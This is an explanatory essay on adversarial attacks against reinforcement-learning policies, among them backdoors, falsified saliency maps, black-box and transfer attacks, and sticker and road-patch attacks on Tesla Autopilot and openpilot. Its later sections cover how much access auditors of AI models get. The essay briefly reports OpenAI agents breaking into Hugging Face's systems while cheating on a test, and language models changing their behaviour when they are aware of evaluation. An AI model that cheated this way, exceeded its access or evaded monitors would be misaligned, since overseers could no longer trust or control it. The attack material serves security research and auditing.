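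Backdoors are the clearest case in which an explanation helps the defender more than the attacker. To plant one, an attacker tampers with training so that the policy behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears, such as a small pattern in the camera frame. Only the attacker knows about the trigger, so an explanation that reveals it helps the policy's owner. SHINE, a 2024 method described in the survey by Cheng and colleagues, first uses explanations of recorded games to find the states in which a trigger was probably active. It then looks for the features that influenced the policy in all of those states and treats them as the trigger. Finally, it retrains the policy to ignore the trigger while preserving its performance in an environment without it.

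### Falsified explanations

These defences assume that the explanation is correct. Guo and colleagues note that many methods for explaining trained networks are themselves vulnerable to attack. Saliency maps show why. The map depends on the gradient, which can change sharply even where the policy's output hardly changes. Suppose the probability of "left" depends on one input $x$ as

$$0.5 + 0.01\sin(100x).$$

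If an attacker raises $x$ from 0 to 0.016, the probability rises only from 0.50 to 0.51, but the gradient falls from 1 to almost zero. The robot behaves almost as before, but the map now shows the input as irrelevant.

An attacker could use such changes to hide a trigger from a search like SHINE's, or to direct the repair at the wrong features. An attacker could also exploit a defence that acts on explanations during play. If the runner ignores the blocker whenever an explanation marks the blocker as misleading, a false explanation could make the runner ignore an ordinary blocker.

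## Attacks on robots and cars whose policies are secret

Several of the attacks guided by explanations worked without the victim's weights. A developer who keeps the weights secret denies an attacker gradients and a private copy of the policy to practise against. How much protection this gives depends on what the attacker can use instead.

Even if the victim's weights are hidden, an attacker may still be able to query the victim repeatedly, imitate recordings of it, train a surrogate policy in its environment, or reuse a disturbance computed on another policy, perhaps one for a different task.

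### Attackers who can only listen

Training a surrogate takes more access than the label "black-box" suggests. In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) wrote that existing black-box attacks on agents assumed "unbounded access to the environment", which they considered unrealistic. An attacker can collect photographs like the ones used to train an image classifier, but an agent's training data come from its own actions and the environment's responses. An attacker can't easily reproduce those data without the environment.

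Inkawhich and colleagues consider attackers who can alter the frames that reach the victim but cannot run the game. These attackers can listen to only some of the signals that pass between the agent and its environment. For example, a vehicle might send its camera images over a wireless network to a server, which returns actions through a separate channel. An attacker might intercept the images but find the actions encrypted.

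Each attacker trains a network on the signals it can intercept, uses that network's gradients to alter frames, and passes the altered frames to the victim. The table compares the results with those from a surrogate trained in the victim's own game.

| Signals the attacker sees | What its network predicts | Strength of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | The next frame | Generally weaker than the surrogate, but about equal in Breakout |
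| Frames and rewards | The victim's future reward | Generally needs larger disturbances than the surrogate |
| Frames and actions | The victim's next action | About equal to the surrogate in all four games |

The victims were DQN and PPO agents playing four Atari games. Small random noise hurt ordinary agents considerably, so Inkawhich and colleagues trained their victims to cope with it. Noise alone therefore can't explain the damage from the attacks, though it might in some earlier transfer experiments.

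This attacker sees only frames, and doesn't know which actions the victim takes or what counts as winning. But the position of a paddle in the next frame shows how the victim moved it, so a network that learns to predict frames also learns something about the policy. Inkawhich and colleagues think this worked best in Breakout because each frame there follows exactly from the one before. In Pong, the next frame also depends on how the opponent moves its paddle.

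An attacker who sees frames, rewards and actions can also choose when to attack. The attacker predicts the next frame for every possible action, estimates the victim's future reward from each, and attacks when the estimates differ widely. This worked much better than attacking at random moments, but worse than timing based on a surrogate.

These attackers needed many recordings. If each training iteration used one batch of 64 examples, each network learned from about 5 million recorded steps, which a robot acting ten times a second would take about six days to produce. Extra computation also helped them less than it would have with the real weights. An attack that refined each disturbance over many gradient steps did no better than expected from a single step, probably because it overfitted the disturbance to the stand-in network.

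### Disturbances that carry over between games

An attacker might not need recordings of the victim. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested whether a disturbance computed for an agent playing one Atari game also works against agents playing other games. Korkmaz wanted to find out whether the games share features that make policies fragile, but the results also matter for secrecy.

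Korkmaz took one frame from a random moment in a game and computed a very small disturbance that changed the player's action there. The next step was to add that same disturbance, scaled to a fixed size, to every frame of another game. The measure of damage is

$$\text{impact} = \frac{\text{normal score} - \text{score under attack}}{\text{normal score} - \text{worst score}},$$

where the worst score is what the player gets by choosing its worst action every time. An impact of 1 means that the attack did as much harm as that. The table gives averages over ten games.

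| Game under attack | New disturbance for each frame | One disturbance from the same game | One disturbance from another game | Random noise of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

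In several games, a fixed disturbance did more damage than one recomputed for each frame. In JamesBond, for example, this happened because the recomputed disturbances pushed the player towards a different action each time, while the fixed one kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles.

The disturbances in the table came from a method that concentrates its changes on relatively few pixels. Transfer between games was less reliable when Korkmaz used a more common method. Disturbances from other games then did no more damage than noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot, though they still had an impact above 0.9 in RoadRunner and Pong.

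Policies trained to resist attacks were vulnerable too. A disturbance computed on an ordinary CrazyClimber player had an impact of 0.55 on a RoadRunner player and 0.66 on a Pong player, both trained to resist attacks. The attacker in these tests knew nothing about the victim but controlled every frame it received. Atari games also supply their frames in a common format, whereas two robots with different cameras would not.

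### A black-box attack that beat white-box ones

Queries are the most direct substitute for weights, but an attacker may not have time to make them. In the experiments of Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SEBA*, a query attack called SimBA needed 400 queries per frame, so a robot that acts ten times a second would have to answer 4,000 trial frames every second. (This Huang did not write the 2017 Atari study.) SEBA makes all its queries in advance. Its attacker can run the environment, submit frames to the victim, and see the victim's actions and rewards, but sees nothing inside the victim. Training works as follows:

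1. Run the victim on altered frames and record its actions, the rewards and the frames that follow.
2. Use these records to train a Q-function that predicts how much reward the victim will collect if the attack continues. For an altered frame $\tilde{x}_t$ and action $a_t$, the target is

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}_{t+1})}\big[Q(\tilde{x}_{t+1}, a)\big].$$

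3. Keep that Q-function fixed and train a second network, the generator, to produce disturbances that lower it. A third network tries to tell altered frames from originals, which pushes the generator towards changes that are hard to see.
4. Repeat the last three steps. A learned world model adds four imagined steps to each real one, so that the attacker needs less time in the environment.

Huang, Jin and colleagues tested SEBA on five simulated control tasks with camera input. All attackers could change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the victim's average reward. MAD was the strongest of the five white-box attacks on every task. It uses the victim's network to push each action as far as possible from the one the victim would normally take.

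| Task | No attack | MAD, white-box | SimBA, black-box | SEBA, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859 | 29.0 | 52.2 | 1.6 |
| Walker Walk | 944 | 149.6 | 68.8 | 35.7 |
| Walker Run | 718 | 38.6 | 32.9 | 17.1 |
| Reacher Hard | 871 | 26.2 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Hopper Stand | 850 | 1.3 | 4.9 | 1.3 |

SEBA did the most damage on four tasks and roughly tied with MAD on the fifth. It used 160,000 steps in the environment and 800,000 queries to the victim during training, but none during the attack.

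### Why the attacks with the weights did worse

MAD maximises the change in the victim's action at the current step, whether or not that change leads to harm later. Suppose an attacker with the corridor robot's weights can turn it 30 degrees at each step, but alternates between left and right because both turns are equally far from going straight. After six steps, the robot is still pointing down the corridor. An attacker without the weights who can turn it only 10 degrees at each step, but always turns it left, will have turned it 60 degrees by then and steered it into the wall.

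SEBA's Q-function gives the attacker this kind of direction because it is trained on whole episodes under attack. When Huang, Jin and colleagues trained it on unaltered frames instead, the attack weakened, and the victim's reward on Walker Walk rose from 36 to 118. The attacker needed to know how the victim would fare if the disturbances continued, and could not have learned this from the victim's own Q-function.

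But looking ahead can't be the whole explanation. The white-box attack PA-AD also plans over whole episodes, and it did worse than MAD on all five tasks. Huang, Jin and colleagues attribute this to the size of the search, since each frame contains about 21,000 numbers. SimBA also beat MAD on three tasks without using the weights.

An attacker with the weights could have run SimBA, or SEBA itself, on a private copy of the victim. As with the failed classifier defences, the black-box attack's better result is a sign that the white-box attacks were weaker than they could have been. The table compares particular methods and doesn't measure how much having the weights helps an attacker.

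The weights could also improve SEBA directly. An altered frame lowers the victim's reward by changing its action, so the full gradient of the Q-function has two parts:

$$\frac{dQ}{d\tilde{x}} = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial \tilde{x}} + \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial \tilde{x}}.$$

The last factor measures how the victim's action responds to each pixel. Computing it requires the victim's weights, so SEBA must omit the second part. Huang, Jin and colleagues did not test a version that includes that part.

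In their Atari tests, PA-AD, which plans using the victim's weights, was the strongest attack on all three games. On Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, it cut the victim's score from 21 to −21, while SEBA cut it to 3. On Alien, the victim's score fell from 8,858 to 443 under PA-AD and to 982 under SEBA. However, PA-AD used 25 times as many steps in the environment, so an attacker with limited practice might still prefer SEBA.

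### Learning what is unsafe from safe behaviour

The best way to measure the value of the weights is to run the same attack with and without them. Fan, Jiang and colleagues did this on a real robot in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026). They attacked policies trained with safe reinforcement learning, in which a policy has to earn reward while keeping a safety cost below a limit. The cost might count the moments when a car drives too fast.

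The attacker gets recordings of 20 safe trips and an environment for the same task, but no weights, no queries and no list of the safety rules. Its method rests on a simple idea: if safe controllers avoid certain situations and a careless one does not, those situations are probably dangerous. The attack has three stages:

1. Train a dynamics model $f$ on the recordings, to predict the next observation from the present one and the action.
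2. Train a surrogate policy $\hat\pi$ in the environment, along with a network $\hat c$ that learns to tell the surrogate's observations from the recorded ones. It gives high scores to situations that the surrogate gets into and the safe controller does not. The surrogate has to earn reward while keeping this score low.
3. During the attack, look for an altered observation $\tilde{x}$ within the allowed limit that maximises

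$$\hat c\big(f(x, \hat\pi(\tilde{x}))\big).$$

The attacker looks for a false observation that would make its own surrogate do something dangerous, and hopes the victim will respond in the same way. It computes every gradient from its own three networks.

Fan and colleagues ran this attack on five simulated driving and flying tasks, with three limits on the size of the disturbance for each. In one task, a car must stay inside a corridor and under a speed limit. At the largest disturbance, the average number of unsafe steps in a 300-step trip rose from 0.1 to 257. The attack did more harm than random noise in 12 of the 15 combinations. Random noise did more harm in the other three, all with small disturbances. In 7 of the 12, the attack also beat two attacks that used the victim's own estimates of reward and safety cost.

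The victims often kept earning about as much reward as usual. In one driving simulator, the number of unsafe steps rose from 0.01 to 12 per trip, while the average reward fell only from 256 to 247. An operator who monitored only the reward might not notice the attack.

Withholding recordings of the victim wouldn't have helped much either. Fan and colleagues repeated the attack using recordings of other safe policies for the same task. Over 11 pairs of policies, the resulting cost was a median of 1.03 times the cost with the victim's own recordings. The attacker therefore needs examples of someone doing the task safely, which developers may publish to help others train safe controllers.

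### The same attack with and without the weights

The real robot was a small wheeled vehicle on an indoor track. Its policy received 130 numbers, made up of a compressed version of the camera image plus the robot's speed and turning rate. Fan and colleagues altered these numbers inside the software and did not try to fool the camera, so an attacker would first have to break into the robot's perception system.

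In the table, cost is the share of steps in each 300-step segment in which the robot moved or turned too fast, or had already left the track. The "largest change" attack, like MAD, is designed to change the robot's action as much as possible.

| Attack | What it uses from the victim | Segments in which the robot left the track | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| Random noise | Nothing | 0 of 5 | 8% |
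| Largest change, through a surrogate | Nothing | 4 of 10 | 35% |
| Demonstration-guided, through a surrogate | Nothing | 17 of 19 | 65% |
| Highest estimated safety cost | Its estimate of future safety cost | 3 of 10 | 23% |
| Largest change | Its weights | 5 of 5 | 84% |
| Demonstration-guided | Its weights | 5 of 5 | 82% |

Access to the weights increased the effect of the largest-change attack by 49 percentage points and that of the demonstration-guided attack by 17 points. The 17-point difference could easily be due to chance with so few segments (p = 0.24). A good idea of what is dangerous made up for much of the missing access, but with the weights, the cruder largest-change attack did just as well as the demonstration-guided one.

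The attack that used the robot's own safety estimate did less harm than either surrogate attack, even though the surrogate attacks had no access to the victim. The safety estimate hardly changed within the allowed disturbance, and its gradient mostly pushed the robot to slow down.

Fan and colleagues also tried to protect the simulated controllers. Adding noise or random behaviour to the recordings sometimes weakened the attack and sometimes made it much stronger. Training the controllers against attacks helped on one task but made them more vulnerable on another. Training the policy to respond similarly to slightly different observations protected it best. In one task, this cut the average number of unsafe steps from 97 to 0.8, but in another, the policy trained this way earned less than half the original's reward even without an attack.

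### How Tencent studied Tesla's Autopilot

Commercial driving software is a harder target than any of these, because its makers don't supply a simulator or publish recordings of its internal signals. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Keen Security Lab at the Chinese internet company Tencent, describes how the lab attacked Tesla's driver-assistance system in a Model S.

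The researchers first used a software vulnerability to take full control of the car's Autopilot computer. The firmware was not encrypted, so they could reverse-engineer it to learn how it processed camera images. They could then replace an image just before it reached the neural network and read the result. The network itself remained a black box because Tesla had converted its calculations to a compact format and compiled some of its layers into a form the researchers couldn't read.

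The researchers therefore had to search by trial and error. Standard black-box methods were too slow because the car took at least a second to evaluate each trial image. At that rate, SimBA's 400 queries for a single frame would take nearly seven minutes. The researchers instead used particle swarm optimisation, which starts with 50 random disturbances and moves each one towards its own best version so far and the best found by the whole group.

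The researchers tried this on Autopilot's automatic wipers, which switch on when a network detects rain in a camera image. One run of the search raised the network's rain score for an image from 0.01 to 0.82, with changes that a person could hardly see. Nobody can alter individual pixels from outside the car, so the researchers then put a television in front of it and searched for a pattern to display. They found one that started the wipers on a dry windscreen.

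Tencent Keen Security Lab next attacked Autopilot's lane recognition. Patches around a lane line could make Autopilot miss the line on a real road, but a driver would probably notice such conspicuous patches. The lab concluded that lane recognition was robust against this attack. Making the car detect a nonexistent line was easier. The researchers stuck a few small markers on the ground at a junction, and the car, steering itself, followed them into the oncoming lane.

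The break-in was needed only for the research. Anyone can put stickers on a road, and neither the wiper attack nor the lane attack requires control of the target car's computer. The attack on KataGo was similar, in that people could use it without the access that had been necessary to find it. (A third demonstration, in which the researchers steered the car with a gamepad, did depend on the break-in.)

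Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's replies. Tesla said that drivers would not encounter a television in front of the windscreen, and that the lane attack was not a real-world concern because a driver can take over at any time and should be ready to. It also said that security updates in 2017 and 2018 had already fixed the main vulnerability behind the gamepad demonstration. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the research "Solid work by Keen", according to the South China Morning Post.

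Tesla's response to the lane attack depends on the driver reacting in time, which the sticker test did not measure. Fixing the vulnerability does not by itself change how the network interprets a row of stickers.

### Did open source make the Tesla attack possible?

*Red Teaming with Mind Reading* instead says that software licences required Tesla to open-source Autopilot in 2019, and that this made it easy for the Tencent lab to test the system.

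The lab's report does not support this. Its description of the method mentions no source code released by Tesla, and the researchers would hardly have needed to decipher a compiled program if they had its source code. They also lacked white-box access to the network, and their failed attempts with standard methods suggest that the work was difficult.

The dates also weaken Autopilot as evidence that publishing a policy is dangerous. The break-in worked on Autopilot software from 2018, and Tesla closed the vulnerability in an update later that year. *Over-the-Air*, by Nie, Liu and colleagues at the same lab, describes remote attacks on Tesla cars as early as 2016 and 2017. The lab had therefore found its own way to break into Tesla cars before 2019, which makes Autopilot better evidence of what skilled outsiders can do to a secret policy.

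### A road patch for openpilot

The driver-assistance system openpilot is open source. It runs on a device mounted like a dashcam, finds the lane with a neural network, and steers through the car's diagnostic port. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) attacked it with a road patch that looks like dirt. They could download the software, so they did not need to break into a car first. In their conference slides, they describe openpilot's design as representative and its performance as close to that of Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise.

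A road patch is harder to design than an altered frame, because one fixed pattern has to work in every frame as the car approaches. Each frame also depends on how the car responded to earlier ones. If the patch makes the car drift left, the camera sees the patch from further left in the next frame. The designer therefore has to predict how the car will move as well as how the network will respond.

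*Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020), a preliminary study of such patches, treats the attack as an optimisation problem over consecutive frames. Its patch made a state-of-the-art lane-keeping system leave its lane in as little as 1.3 seconds. That leaves very little time for the driver to take over, as Tesla said drivers could in its answer to the sticker attack. *Demo* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021) later demonstrated the patch attack on a production-level simulator and in a physical set-up.

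The Autopilot and openpilot studies differ in too many ways to show how much the open code helped the attackers. The teams attacked different systems with different methods, and a row of stickers at a junction is a much simpler design than a patch optimised over many frames. The clearest difference is that the Tencent researchers first had to find a vulnerability, decipher a program and wait a second for each trial, while anyone can run openpilot's network on their own computer.

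Selling its cars also limited Tesla's secrecy. The Tencent researchers had their own Model S, and they developed the television pattern by showing trial images to its camera. Tesla could not limit these trials because it did not own the car, whereas the owner of a policy that runs only on a server could have.

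## Giving auditors access to model internals

Tencent's researchers had to hack into a car before they could test its driving policy. An auditor is also an outsider, but usually has the developer's permission. In a 2024 paper on audits, Casper and colleagues argue that developers should let auditors do far more than submit queries. At the time, outside auditors of the leading AI systems were not publicly known to have much more access than that. Many of the paper's examples are language models, which count as policies when they choose an agent's actions. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and so has an interest in better access.

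### What queries miss

An auditor who can only submit inputs has to guess which ones matter. Suppose a language model has a backdoor triggered by one sequence of five words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ such sequences, so the auditor will almost certainly never submit the right one, and the model will seem normal.

Access to a model's internals can help auditors find hidden flaws. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes language models with hidden deceptive behaviour that standard tests missed but researchers could detect from the models' activations. But other researchers had planted that behaviour deliberately, and a flaw that arises by accident may be harder to recognise.

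According to Casper and colleagues, internal access lets an auditor do several things that queries do not:

- *Attack the activations.* Text comes in separate words, so an auditor can't nudge a sentence slightly, as the Atari attackers nudged pixels. But activations are ordinary numbers, which the auditor can nudge. If no change up to a given size in one layer makes the model misbehave, then no change of wording that shifts the layer by less than that can do so either. The test can raise false alarms, because some changes to the activations may not correspond to any possible input.
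- *Look for stored information.* An auditor might worry that a model adapts its answers to the user's politics. With queries, the auditor can only collect examples. With activations, the auditor can train a classifier to tell whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative. If no classifier can tell, the model probably lacks the information it would need to adapt its answers.
- *Fine-tune a copy.* Further training on a few harmful examples can almost completely undo a language model's safety training. An auditor who tries this learns which abilities the safety training only hid, and so what a thief could bring back.
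- *Test the parts separately.* If the corridor robot never hits a wall, an auditor with only queries can't tell whether its policy steers well or an emergency brake keeps saving it.

Internal access doesn't guarantee a better audit. Barez and colleagues note that some current tools for reading activations have not clearly helped AI agents audit other models. They also warn of false confidence. An auditor who examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception has not ruled one out in the other 70%.

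Queries can also achieve more than they seem to when similar models have public weights, because an auditor limited to queries can compute attacks on a public model and then try them on the audited one. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

### Code, documents and training data

Some problems are easier to find in a developer's files than in the model. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Records of how a developer collected human feedback might show that it came from an unrepresentative group, which would suggest what biases to test for. Auditors can also use internal test results to see what the developer has already checked, and earlier versions of the weights to help judge whether a fix worked.

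Access to the developer's code helps auditors fine-tune the model. A developer may spend weeks or months finding settings that make fine-tuning work. Without the code, an auditor who has to start again might fail and wrongly conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

An agent's auditor also needs a copy of the agent's environment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked for this in October 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access as an employee who studies similar questions, including access to training code and the company's simulation tools.

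### Safeguards against leaks

Every person with access is someone who might leak the weights or a trade secret. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards.

The technical safeguard is "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor's programs run on the developer's server and the auditor receives only the results. But the results can reveal the weights. A unit in a neural network multiplies each incoming activation by a weight. If the server returns an activation of 0.5 and a product of 0.15, the auditor can divide the product by the activation and learn that the weight is 0.3.

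Reporting only the sums of these products doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a layer computes $z = Wa$ from $n$ activations, and the auditor sees both $a$ and $z$. After $n$ runs with independent activations, the auditor can put the results side by side as matrices $A$ and $Z$ and solve

$$Z = WA \quad \Rightarrow \quad W = ZA^{-1}.$$

Running a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs 4,096 times would reveal all 16.8 million of its weights, apart from rounding errors. Casper and colleagues think showing an auditor a small subset of the weights would probably be harmless. A rule against sharing weights can therefore block safe requests and allow unsafe ones. Someone has to judge each request, and the developer has reasons to refuse too many, so Casper and colleagues propose a process for settling disputes.

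In one variation, the auditor inspects a mock model freely, develops tests on it, and then submits them to run on the real one. This limits what the auditor sees of the real model, but the mock model may not have the same flaws, so the auditor can't use it to follow up an unexpected result. The developer still has to check what the final tests reveal.

Under the physical safeguard, the auditor works in a secure room at the developer's offices and can have full white-box access without the limits of a remote service. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly inspects nuclear sites in person, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. A secure room can stop an auditor from leaving with billions of weights, but not from remembering a design idea or a weakness. Developers can ask auditors to sign confidentiality agreements, as employees do, but Casper and colleagues doubt that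 these will work as well for auditors unless outside law supports them.

The legal safeguards come from financial auditing. Auditors receive training in confidentiality and sign contracts that penalise leaks. Each engagement has written terms, and US law restricts conflicts of interest. These measures deter leaks by threatening punishment, but they can't undo a leak and do little against a hacker who steals an auditor's notes. METR (2026) tries to limit the damage from leaks and theft by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and restricting who knows what.

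Casper and colleagues argue that these safeguards could reduce the risk from an auditor to about the risk from an employee. Employees may even be the greater risk, because competitors try to hire them. But auditors come in addition to employees, so giving them access still raises the total risk somewhat.

### The case for starting with queries

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, ask how little access an auditor needs. They point out that the more an auditor sees, the closer the auditor is to being able to rebuild the system. Overly broad access could therefore make a company lose its competitive advantage, or let bad actors exploit the system's weaknesses.

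Cen and Alur conclude that auditors need at least black-box access. Auditors can't determine how the finished model behaves from its training data, its training methods or its architecture without the weights, because developers could use any of these to produce models that behave quite differently. Cen and Alur compare a black-box audit to crash-testing a car, and an audit with access to the weights to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every component.

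They see several advantages in queries:

- The developer doesn't have to reveal code or data.
- One standard test can cover many systems, and it still works after a developer changes the architecture.
- Auditors need less time and technical skill.
- Auditors can try situations that have not yet arisen.
- The answers are faithful. A manager who knows that an auditor is watching can pretend to hire fairly, but Cen and Alur say that an AI system's answers are guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice.

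The last of these no longer holds for advanced language models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to joint work with OpenAI showing how models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. An Atari-playing agent is unlikely to have this problem, since it has no notion of a test. Standard tests have another weakness. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the questions can correct the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying flaw.

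The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries are often not enough, since they can't show, for example, what the developers intended or whether they were careful. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned this from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the formula might have made Facebook justify it.

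To decide how much more access an auditor needs, they treat an audit as a statistical test. Suppose the developer has to show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 requests. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 random requests would be

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05.$$

An auditor who sees 3,000 answers without a failure can rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 or more, with a 5% risk of error. If the law presumed that the model was safe, the auditor would instead have to prove that it failed too often. The presumption determines who has to produce the evidence, and therefore who is at a disadvantage when access is too limited to produce any.

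The calculation applies only to requests like those the auditor sampled. An attacker doesn't choose requests at random, and needs only one that works. Querying a model is an easy and adequate way to measure how often it fails in ordinary use, but Casper and colleagues have the better argument about what a determined attacker could find.

### Interpretability research and misuse

Auditors who examine a model's internals rely on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour. Most of this research is public, so attackers can read it. Barez and colleagues call its methods inherently dual-use. A published account of how a model refuses dangerous requests could help someone bypass the refusal. If attackers learn which internal signals a monitoring system uses, they can look for inputs that don't trigger them. A method for correcting a model's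 factual errors can also insert false information.

Barez and colleagues classify this risk as current, although their examples are hypothetical. But researchers have already used knowledge of internal mechanisms to defeat safeguards in models with public weights.

As with explanation-guided attacks on game-playing agents, how much this adds to the danger depends on what attackers can already do. An attacker who has the weights can remove safety training by fine-tuning, without understanding how the model works. Without the weights, an attacker can't read or change the model's internals, so a published analysis only helps them choose better inputs.

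Barez and colleagues advise researchers to weigh the possible harm before publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and to withhold them when the harm warrants it. Anyone who finds a flaw in a deployed model should work with the developer to fix it before publishing the details. Developers should use several independent safeguards and test them against adversaries who know exactly how they work, much as Kerckhoffs recommended for ciphers.

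Still, they reject these risks as an argument against open research. Openness lets outsiders check results, repeat experiments and find failures that might otherwise stay hidden. Research can stay open while some findings are withheld, if researchers publish general methods and delay only the details of a particular unrepaired flaw. A delay helps less when the weights are public, because downloaded copies stay unrepaired.

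### What auditors, readers and downloaders learn

Audits, audit reports and published weights give different people different abilities.

| Who | What they get | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor under contract | The files, staff and computations that the agreement covers | The contract, the developer's supervision and the end of the audit |
| A reader of the audit report | The auditor's conclusions and whatever evidence the developer lets the auditor publish | Redactions, and no private access to the model |
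| Anyone who downloads the weights | A copy to run, inspect and change | Their own skill and computing power |

METR's work for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows how much more an auditor can see than the public. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In 2026, METR read the full version of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6, while the public got a redacted one (METR, 2026).

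Readers then have to trust the auditor about evidence they can't see. In a review of another Anthropic risk report, METR says that the report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a survey about model use. METR also tries to mark where its own conclusions rely on such evidence. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that the companies' redactions hid nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement helps readers judge the report without giving attackers anything to use.

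In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Cen and Alur worry about this kind of information. Knowing that the vulnerabilities exist does little to help an attacker, but a full description could be very useful until OpenAI fixes them. The argument that white-box methods favour defenders can therefore extend to auditors, provided that the developer receives the details first.

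### Legal powers and duties

Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission the power to demand access to a general-purpose AI model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. The Commission can request access through programming interfaces or other appropriate technical means, including source code. The article does not mention weights by name, although "other appropriate technical means" could include them. How much evaluators can examine depends on the kind of programming interface the Commission requests, since one might allow only queries and another might let them run any computation they like.

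A legal duty to hold an audit, like the one in Illinois's SB 315, does not by itself determine what the auditor may see. Cen and Alur give the example of New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. City rules specify which statistics the audit must report but let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

The strongest promises of access in 2026 were voluntary. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. In September, Anthropic committed to "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. The evaluators would be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic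 have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Casper and colleagues' legal safeguards include rules against such conflicts, but no rule required Anthropic to follow them.

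CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, under an agreement with Anthropic, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted information. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, investigate narrower questions and need approval to publish.

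According to CNA's account of the agreement, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. The account does not mention weights. White-box access requires the architecture, so on this account METR does not have white-box access, despite its "employee-level" access. A shorter CNA report, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, instead lists "certain model architecture details" among the things Anthropic may redact. That would be a looser restriction, because METR could see the details but not publish them.

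### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said it was offering them model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needs.

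A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from some point in training, but an auditor can have access to one without seeing the weights. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo Research can send queries to checkpoints. The table combines what these reports, Mother Jones and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* say about each assessor.

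| Assessor | What it examines | Reported access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls | Code, datasets, training results and queries to checkpoints |
| Goodfire | Models during training, with interpretability tools | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Terms to be agreed with OpenAI |
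| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |

Apollo Research therefore has black-box access to the models, plus much of the code and data that Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to see. Goodfire's access is probably the closest to white-box, because interpretability tools normally need a model's activations. None of these accounts mentions letting an assessor copy the weights.

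OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes several safeguards that Casper and colleagues proposed: a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution, disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off" periods.

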